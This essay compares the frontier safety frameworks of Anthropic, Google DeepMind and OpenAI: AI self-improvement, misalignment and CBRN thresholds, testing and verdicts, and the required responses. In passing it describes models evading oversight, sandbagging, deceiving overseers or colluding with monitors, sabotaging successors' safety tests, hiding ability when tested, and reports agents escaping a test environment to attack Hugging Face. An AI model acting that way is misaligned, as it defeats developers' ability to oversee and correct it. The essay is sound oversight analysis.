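Anthropic's baseline had another problem. Suppose that easy discoveries ran out and progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress relative to a world without it, because one year would bring what otherwise took two, even though progress was no faster than before. The earlier wording arguably covered this case because it compared progress only with what would have happened without AI.

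In July 2026 Anthropic added the comparison with past rates and explained that a company would not meet the acceleration test if a slowdown elsewhere kept cancelling out its gains from AI. Progress in that case may well be steady rather than runaway. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn, and it concedes that this has been hard to define. Under this wording, a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the acceleration test. Only the replacement test would then apply, and that requires models that can do everything.

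### How DeepMind's and OpenAI's levels compare

| Threshold | What has to be true | Baseline | Cost or duration | Words left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers | Its own staff | Up to five times the staff's cost | "Fully substitute" |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Expected and past rates without significant AI help | A year, in the policy's example | "Plausible", "substantially" |
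| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has accelerated | "Historical rates" | None stated | "Substantially" |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities | Google's own teams | Roughly the same total cost | "Any team", "approximately comparable" |
| OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | None stated | "Highly performant" |
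| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | The model is a superhuman research scientist | None stated | None stated | "Superhuman" |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | The model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | "Several months" | "Generational", "several" |

All three companies have one threshold for models replacing researchers and another for how fast progress has become. The replacement thresholds differ mainly in the cost they allow. Models that could do all the research for three times what the staff cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly equal costs. DeepMind's phrase "any team" is also ambiguous. It probably means that the model could replace whichever team is chosen, but it could also mean that replacing a single team is enough, which would be a far lower threshold.

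DeepMind's acceleration level is worded entirely in the past tense, so it is reached only after someone has used the model to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up. Anthropic can act on an expectation of acceleration, which gives it more warning but also leaves more room for disagreement.

OpenAI's High threshold is the only one of the seven that is clearly an early marker. OpenAI says that reaching it suggests self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and that by then the company will need to have made significant progress preparing for Critical. Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible but has not written any for AI research. High still measures an input to research, since giving every researcher even a very good assistant may do little to speed up research overall.

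It is also unclear how the word "every" applies when researchers use AI so unevenly. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile were spending over $7,000 a day on agents, more than ten times the median. OpenAI also said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. That goal is separate from the framework, and an intern is presumably less useful than a mid-career engineer.

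OpenAI's example for Critical is the improvement from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks. A fivefold acceleration implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024. A forum essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that both indicators come too late. It argues that a superhuman research scientist is already what the company is supposed to be preparing for. If "several months" means six, the lagging indicator would apply only after 30 months' worth of progress, which the essay rounds up to three years.

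The essay also argues that nobody can measure the lagging indicator. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to compare one release with another. Even for the best-measured trend, the efficiency of algorithms in the first stage of training, the estimate from the research institute Epoch AI has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. This is a fair point, but it counts more against Anthropic's doubling than against a fivefold change, because a doubling would fit well inside such a range.

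The essay instead proposes a halt when models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person two months, which is about as long as a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading AI conference. METR publishes a measure of this kind, and an independent body would apply it. But by May 2026, as Anterola and colleagues note, METR's benchmark contained only a few tasks that the best models could not do, so it was becoming unreliable at the capability levels the proposal would need it to measure. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework, so OpenAI's wording may change anyway.

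### A floor based on the pace of progress

Anterola and colleagues argue that the three companies' acceleration thresholds have more in common than the wording suggests. They compare how much extra progress each would allow beyond the ordinary trend. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate for a year, and OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for "several months", which they take to be three:

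Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 extra months of progress

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 extra months of progress

DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to fit either OpenAI's or Anthropic's threshold. The paper therefore proposes a common minimum of AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This follows OpenAI's version because it takes a more capable model to reach, so no company would have to accept a stricter rule than its own. OpenAI's threshold matches Anthropic's only if "several" months means three. If it means six, OpenAI's would allow 24 extra months of progress, twice as many as Anthropic's.

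To measure progress they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The calculation compares a company's newest frontier model with one it released at least three months earlier:

rate of progress = gain in score ÷ time between the two releases

A company reaches the floor if this rate is at least five times its baseline rate. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024, because a moving baseline could hide a steady acceleration, just as it can hide a steady rise in uplift.

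Anterola and colleagues tried the method on Claude Mythos Preview, using approximate scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Scores rose 16 points in 134 days, from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 161 for Mythos in April 2026. The baseline was an earlier 16-point gain, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 357 days. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as in the baseline period, well short of five times.

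It was still more than twice as fast. By the same measure, though, those 134 days added only about seven months of extra progress, short of the twelve in Anthropic's threshold. Benchmark scores also can't show whether automation was the cause.

The proposal drops the question of what caused an acceleration. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether a sudden increase in computing power explains it, but they think faster progress may deserve extra precautions whatever the cause. Ignoring the cause seems right for a common minimum, since outsiders can see scores and dates far more easily than who or what did the research. A company could still manipulate the dates by delaying a release to make its progress look slower, so they suggest outside audits.

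A larger weakness is that the equivalence between the companies holds for extra progress, while the floor limits speed. A company that ran at three times its baseline for a year would gain 24 extra months, double the amount in the calculation above, without crossing the floor. It could still cross Anthropic's own threshold. The floor also measures only past progress, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, since a new model cannot have contributed to the progress that produced it. And because the floor includes no test of ability, a model that could replace every researcher would not affect it until the company put that model to work.

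### Models that might evade control

The risk from a misaligned model depends on its own tendencies as well as its abilities, unlike the risk from misuse, where the intent comes from the attacker. A model that could sabotage its developer but has no tendency to do so is much less dangerous, but tendencies are hard to establish, especially if the model can detect when it is being tested. Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore define their misalignment thresholds without requiring evidence of bad intent, and consider the model's tendencies when they judge the remaining risk.

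DeepMind's stealth and situational awareness TCL covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight (stealth) and to discover and use relevant facts about the setting in which it is running (situational awareness). A model reaches the level when it has enough of both abilities that, without further safeguards, DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. This wording puts the burden on showing that a model is safe, so a model could reach the level after an inconclusive test. DeepMind treats the level as the point where misalignment risks may begin, and expects them to become severe only around its research CCLs.

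Anthropic's row on "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" depends partly on where the model is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The same model could meet this description at a company where it helps to train and test its successors, but not at one where it answers customers' questions. Anthropic therefore labels the column "capability or usage threshold".

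The harm here is also unusually far removed from its cause. If a model weakened the safety tests for its successor, years might pass before anyone was hurt, and the company might never trace the harm to that model.

OpenAI has no High or Critical threshold for this danger. It deals with it through research categories, for which it promises to study the threats, develop better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It also lists what it calls potential responses:

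| Research category | What the model could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | Report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in another category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety or capability tests than in real use | Find a way round the problem, or assume a cautious upper limit for its abilities |
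| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, spread and cause severe harm by illegal means | Turn this into a category with thresholds |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with models that monitor it, or plant flaws in safety code | Make the safeguards robust to this behaviour if the model is High or Critical in another category |

Two of OpenAI's four responses apply only if the model has reached High or Critical for another capability. If a model becomes able to replicate autonomously, the response is to write a threshold for that ability. OpenAI defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards by tendency as well as ability, so a model that could deceive its overseers but had shown no sign of doing so might not count.

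In its High threshold for cyber, OpenAI warns that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might bypass the company's technical restraints and so compromise its ability to track every other risk. Kahn recounts that in the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and launched an autonomous cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Their behavior seems to closely match OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy, a category for which it had set no threshold.

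## How a company decides that a threshold has been reached

A threshold has no effect until someone at the company judges whether a particular model has reached it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all do this in roughly the same way. They decide which models need testing, run quick automated tests, follow up with slower work by human experts, and leave the judgment to people inside the company.

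### Which models get tested

Google DeepMind does a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version of the model needs another assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and DeepMind believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff check for such gains after rounds of post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. DeepMind may skip the assessment for a small private release, but only if the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a critical capability level.

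OpenAI tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards do not address. This includes major new agents that only its own staff will use. DeepMind says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", but its only firm deadline for a full assessment is external release. A model whose main danger is speeding up AI research inside the company could therefore do so before that assessment is due.

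### Automated tests, human trials and expert judgement

Automated tests come first because they are easy to repeat often. OpenAI gives each one an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. If the results are worrying or unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or several days of testing by outside specialists.

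The 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, the technical report that accompanied their release, describes two kinds of test. Rule-out tests are easier, and failing one is more informative than passing it. Rule-in tests are hard enough that passing one is evidence of real danger. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests because a rule-in test usually requires a trial with human participants.

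Test results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, so companies often test a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. They also give it software tools and more computing time. OpenAI treats even its best results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find better elicitation methods.

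Elicitation can fail for mundane reasons. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in 2025, the product apparently changed partway through and began answering after a single short step of reasoning, often about 15 seconds long. The agent scored below an older model on two sets of biology questions (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025), so anyone who saw only those scores would have underestimated its abilities.

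At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. It weighs all the evidence, so a score above an indicative threshold does not settle the question. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function" and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

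### How early an alert has to come

DeepMind's main tests for dangerous abilities are its "early warning evaluations". For each CCL it also sets an alert threshold, which may combine test results with expert opinion. The alert is supposed to come early enough that no model reaches the CCL before the next full assessment.

How early that is depends on how fast models are improving, how often the company tests them, and how long the safeguards take to prepare. DeepMind publishes no figures for these, so the ones used here are invented. Suppose a CCL corresponds to a score of 80 on an open-ended scale, scores rise 5 points a month, the company tests every four months, and safeguards take two months to prepare.

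alert score = CCL score − monthly rise × (months between tests + months to prepare)

80 − 5 × (4 + 2) = 50

When setting the alert, the company has to allow for the worst case, in which a model scores just under 50 and so doesn't trigger it. The table shows how the company's models would improve from that test onwards, first at the expected pace and then at twice that pace.

| Months after the test | Rising 5 points a month | Rising 10 points a month |
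|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 50, no alert | Just under 50, no alert |
| 3 | 65 | 80, the CCL |
| 4 | 70, the next test sets off the alert | 90, the next test sets off the alert |
| 6 | 80, the CCL, with safeguards ready | 110, with safeguards ready three months late |

At the faster pace, the company would need to lower the alert to 20, or keep it at 50 and test every month. It could also prepare the safeguards in advance, and then a test every three months would be enough. But it may not learn that progress has doubled until the test in month four, which would be too late. A prudent company would therefore set the margin for a faster pace than it expects.

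DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the pace of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is too small. Its first framework set regular intervals for testing, but the current one does not. Its glossary says that alert thresholds sit "marginally earlier" than CCLs, which would not fit the 30-point gap in this example.

When a model sets off an alert, DeepMind assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most of these plans focus on safeguards. But if DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

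Raising the alert threshold can be reasonable. Suppose a model scores 55, and experts then find that the test was too easy and that the dangerous ability corresponds to a score of 90 rather than 80. Moving the alert from 50 to 60 keeps the 30-point margin. But if the CCL still corresponds to 80, the same move cuts the margin to 20 points, and the safeguards could arrive two months late even at the ordinary pace. DeepMind's framework includes none of the numbers an outsider would need to tell these cases apart.

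### "Has reached" and "cannot rule out"

Test results are uncertain, so a company has to decide what to do when it can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 and a model scores 74, with a margin of error of 8 points either way, so its true level could be anywhere from 66 to 82. If the company's rule requires safeguards only when a model has been shown to reach the threshold, this model doesn't need them. But if the rule requires safeguards whenever the company can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, the same result triggers them.

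The first rule puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, while the second puts it on whoever wants to release the model without extra safeguards. The company gains from precise tests under the second rule, because with a margin of error of only 3 points it could show that the model is below 80 and so avoid the safeguards. Under the first rule it gains from imprecise tests, since a model that scores 84 has clearly reached the threshold if the margin is 3 points but not if it is 8.

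Under DeepMind's framework, a model needs safeguards if the assessment indicates that it has reached a CCL, and its risk is acceptable if the assessment indicates that it has not. The framework does not cover cases where the assessment indicates neither. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may clear a model whose automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds. Anthropic's policy in 2025 put the burden of proof on the company. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, it required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it.

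### Anthropic activates ASL-3 protections

Anthropic relied on that standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two sets of protections it had ready. The decision concerned its lower threshold for CBRN weapons, which covers help for amateurs. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below that threshold, but had seen enough improvement to start preparing the ASL-3 protections for its next top model.

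The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The table shows some of the results alongside the cutoffs Anthropic had set. Claude Sonnet 4 is a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time.

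| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon acquisition plans, compared with the internet-only group | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |

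The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with such small groups, since each average had a margin of 13 points either way, and at the extremes the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

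Other evidence pointed to the same conclusion. Deloitte's specialists found that the model substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4's best score in five attempts at the first virology task was above the rule-in line.

Anthropic's verdict on Sonnet 4 involved considerable judgement. The model scored above the rule-out line on both virology tasks, which under Anthropic's own scheme meant it needed further evaluation. Anthropic pointed to the model's weaker results in the planning trial and with the specialists, and released it under the ordinary protections.

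Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two groups of measures that the company applied to Opus 4. To prevent misuse, separate AI models called classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted organizations could get exemptions. Anthropic paid outsiders to report jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous questions, and aimed to strengthen the classifiers against new ones within days or weeks. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls. For instance, two people had to authorize access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made such large files harder to copy unnoticed.

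Anthropic called its activation of the protections for Opus 4 precautionary and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The word "precautionary" makes the step sound more voluntary than it was, because the policy, as Anthropic described it, already required the protections for a model whose status was undecided.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that the existing tests did not strongly show that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, in part because the tests arguably missed important physical obstacles. The tests did show that the danger was plausible, and Epoch AI considered the activation largely justified. Few companies had gathered even this much evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers in July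 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

### OpenAI treats a model as High in biology

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected some successors to o3 to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI still placed o3 below High, but had already given it early versions of the safeguards so that the company could find and fix problems before it needed them.

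A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as High. The company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it reasoned that its earlier models were already on the verge of High and that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level.

The test results were mixed:

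| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Average human score of 40% | Above it, but no better than earlier models |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert score of 42% | Below it, but the best of the models tested |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong PhD-level expert; 80% for experts' consensus answers | Between the two |
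| Ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature | o3 averaged 1.5 correct | 4 correct |
| Tasks chosen by seven biology experts | Success rated from 1 to 10 | About 7.7 on average |

The comparison with o3 probably overstates the improvement, because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong. The seven experts thought the agent could help graduate students and researchers considerably, but they also found that it gave incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

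OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, but it tested something different from Anthropic's. People with scientific backgrounds outside biology took hour-long quizzes about producing abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax, with and without the agent. For abrin, average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. For anthrax, they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. However, the participants used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards on. The results are reassuring about that product, but they are little evidence of whether the underlying model had reached High, because that threshold concerns what a model could do without safeguards.

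OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It also added a two-stage monitor covering all the agent's traffic. The first stage caught 96% of conversations about biology in testing. The second judged whether the content was dangerous, and caught 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples. OpenAI could ban users who sought such help and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. Before release, the UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many dangerous questions, and OpenAI patched them all.

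### Why verdicts have become harder

Many rule-out tests have stopped being useful because models now pass them. By May 2025, even Anthropic's older Sonnet 3.7 was beating the expert average on a set of virology questions. Anthropic also had a programming test meant to rule out the ability to do two to eight hours of software work. The threshold was success in 20% of attempts, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 out of 46, or about 33%. Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out that ability.

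By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had kept applying safeguards in the meantime, which is reasonable when a company "cannot rule out" a danger, but it admitted that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

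Some parts of the thresholds never had their own test. Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered all CBRN weapons, but the company ran its own specific tests only for biology and relied on government partners for the rest. OpenAI uses its biological tests as a guide to chemical dangers too.

The gap is wider at Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, which covers novel weapons. The contents of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview list only one automated evaluation relevant to CB-2. The company's verdicts have also become less confident. Anthropic judged that the next model in the series, Mythos 5, had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

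An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but found the evidence thin. Anthropic's verdict depended mostly on human experts. There were possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them had assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had apparently added no automated CB-2 test since May. In one automated task, the human participants had an estimated two to ten times as many resources as the model, so the test may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks.

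For less capable models, a comparison with a stronger model can replace much of this work. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its automated-research threshold because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. However, an error in the verdict on the stronger model would carry over to the weaker one.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes and have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks. In the invented example, a model that hid 10 points of ability would delay the alert by two months at the ordinary pace, which is also how long the safeguards take to prepare. If hidden ability is a serious possibility, a low score alone cannot rule out a danger.

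Companies still find that models have reached their higher thresholds. OpenAI found in 2026 that Astra had reached Critical for cyber, and Anthropic reached a similar finding on automated research, based partly on a forecast. In biology, however, Anthropic has begun to act before it finds that a threshold has been reached. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against help with novel weapons to the Mythos 5 generation while ruling that the model was below CB-2. The essay proposes official warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which of an attacker's obstacles a model has removed. These would make decisions in that range easier to follow, but each new level would need a test for whether a model has reached it.

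## What each framework says must happen next

Once a company decides that a model has reached a threshold, its framework can call for three kinds of response. The first is a protection already listed in the framework, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights. The second is a process that sets out how staff will choose protections and who must approve them. The third is a report of the company's findings to its board, a government or the public.

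Outsiders can predict much more from a framework that lists a specific measure than from one that describes a process for choosing measures. "Two people must approve access" specifies what will change, while the safeguards chosen under "the committee will approve suitable safeguards" could be strict or weak. A requirement to report need not change anything about the model, though the report may lead someone else to act.

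### OpenAI: safeguards at High, a halt at Critical

The duties that come with OpenAI's High threshold depend on the danger:

| Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external deployment | None |
| Cyber | Yes | For external deployment | For "large-scale internal deployment" |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None | None |

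A model that is High only for self-improvement needs only better security. That fits OpenAI's view of the level as an early marker, but it puts almost no limits on the model's use inside the company, which is where faster AI research would happen.

Under OpenAI's process for selecting safeguards, staff list the plausible ways in which a user or the model itself could cause severe harm, choose a safeguard for each, and decide how to measure its effectiveness and what result would be good enough. They record this in a Safeguards Report, along with known limitations and an estimate of the residual risk. OpenAI gives many examples of possible tests, such as measuring how long it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but warns that they are not a definitive checklist.

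The release then depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Suppose that refusal training stops 90% of dangerous requests and that monitoring catches 90% of the rest in time:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 1% of dangerous requests succeed

The true figure would be higher if tricks that defeat the first layer also tend to defeat the second. Even if 1% is right, it could be acceptable when ten people a year attempt the misuse but far too high when 100,000 do. OpenAI's framework contains no figure of this kind, so outsiders had no published pass mark to compare with the 84% that ChatGPT agent's second monitor achieved.

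A forum essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI does commit not to release a High model until someone has made the judgement, based on a written report. But the people who make the judgement also choose the standard for it.

After reading the report, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the residual risk. The chief executive can also decide without waiting for the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision.

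In all three categories, reaching Critical means OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt would end once OpenAI finished writing the standard, but a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so OpenAI would also have to meet the standard. The framework doesn't explain what counts as development. Training a model to refuse more requests presumably counts, though stopping that training would not make the model safer.

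OpenAI therefore has a strong fallback at Critical, but its framework does not specify the response. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the safeguards that Astra's Critical rating required. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by early December.

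The rewrite may change what triggers a response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, goes further and argues for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks), whether or not the model has reached High. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration for now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also arranges safeguards by stage, with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

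OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind: a security level and a safety case

Google DeepMind separates its security responses from its deployment responses. For security, it uses RAND's scale of security levels (SLs), which defines each level by the strongest attacker it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who make opportunistic attempts, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations. DeepMind adds a "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

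Each critical capability level (CCL) has a recommended security level:

| CCL | Recommended level | DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the amateurs who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyber uplift | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence could limit the damage, and higher security would slow innovation |
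| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Research acceleration | 3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones, though much of the speed-up comes from the systems around it |
| Research automation | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly get far beyond the other CCLs |

The cyber row reflects a deliberate trade-off. DeepMind thinks states might want such a model but recommends a level of security not designed to keep them out.

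The levels are also less strict than they appear. DeepMind presents them as a minimum for the whole industry, but its own model can pass either by reaching the recommended level or because DeepMind "otherwise" judges the security adequate. For instance, it may decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, which would remove the need to protect them from theft. DeepMind follows RAND's goals rather than its concrete measures, and introduces most of its own examples with "may include", so two companies could both claim SL3 with quite different security measures.

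For deployment, DeepMind specifies a procedure. Staff build safeguards against the dangerous ability, test them, and assess the residual risk. If the model has reached a CCL, they also write a safety case to show that the severe risks are down to an acceptable level. For a biological CCL, the argument might run as follows:

1. The model refuses almost all dangerous requests in testing.
2. Hired attackers found a few jailbreaks, and engineers have closed them.
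3. Monitoring would catch most users who found another.
4. Few people have tried to misuse similar models in this way.
5. The remaining chance of severe harm is therefore acceptable.

The main advantage of a safety case over a list of safeguards is that a reviewer can challenge each step, for example by asking how many hours the attackers had. The last step is the weak point, because DeepMind does not publish a figure for "acceptable". An unnamed governance function at DeepMind approves the safety case, which the framework does not require DeepMind to publish.

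DeepMind must carry out the review before it releases the model outside the company. For the two research CCLs, it must also do so before "high-risk" internal use, such as automating machine-learning research. A misuse CCL does not restrict use by Google's own staff, because DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions adequate for them. DeepMind also makes security a condition of further development. A model at a tracked capability level (TCL) needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case.

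DeepMind lists "proactive mitigation plans" among the core components of a frontier safety framework, but it also states that the specific mitigations "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached", where T/CCL covers both kinds of level. It says it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. That is a reasonable concern, since a plan written for chatbots in 2023 would have been of little use for agents that work unattended for days. But DeepMind could still have published a provisional plan and revised it, as it does with its security levels.

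The current version of DeepMind's framework no longer mentions the option of a pause. If the governance function rejects a safety case, the release cannot go ahead, but DeepMind doesn't say what happens next.

### Anthropic: one column for itself and one for the industry

Anthropic's policy has a table with three columns for the thresholds, Anthropic's own plans, and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of competition between companies. The table below summarizes both sets of measures and adds what Anthropic expects of itself.

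| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Novel weapons | Apply protections of the same strength to more uses; advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security around SL4 | Not stated |
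| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Automated research | Security research, logging, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, and reviewed Risk Reports | Security around SL4, controls on insiders up to the chief executive, and evidence that models lack dangerous goals | Only "to lead the industry" in its practices |

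The first row lists an actual measure, Anthropic's promise that its classifiers will be "at least as robust" as its original ones. Anthropic could check this by running the same attacks against the old and new versions. The standard is relative, so it is only as good as the original classifiers, but it bars Anthropic from quietly weakening them.

The columns differ widely for novel weapons. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security that could hold off most state operations, but its own plan refers only to protections of ASL-3 strength. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must protect against. This is the only row in which Anthropic neither predicts how it will compare with the recommendation nor warns that it might fall short.

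When a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, the company's framework requires only a report, which must describe its monitoring. Anthropic may well do more, but the framework doesn't require any new protections at this threshold.

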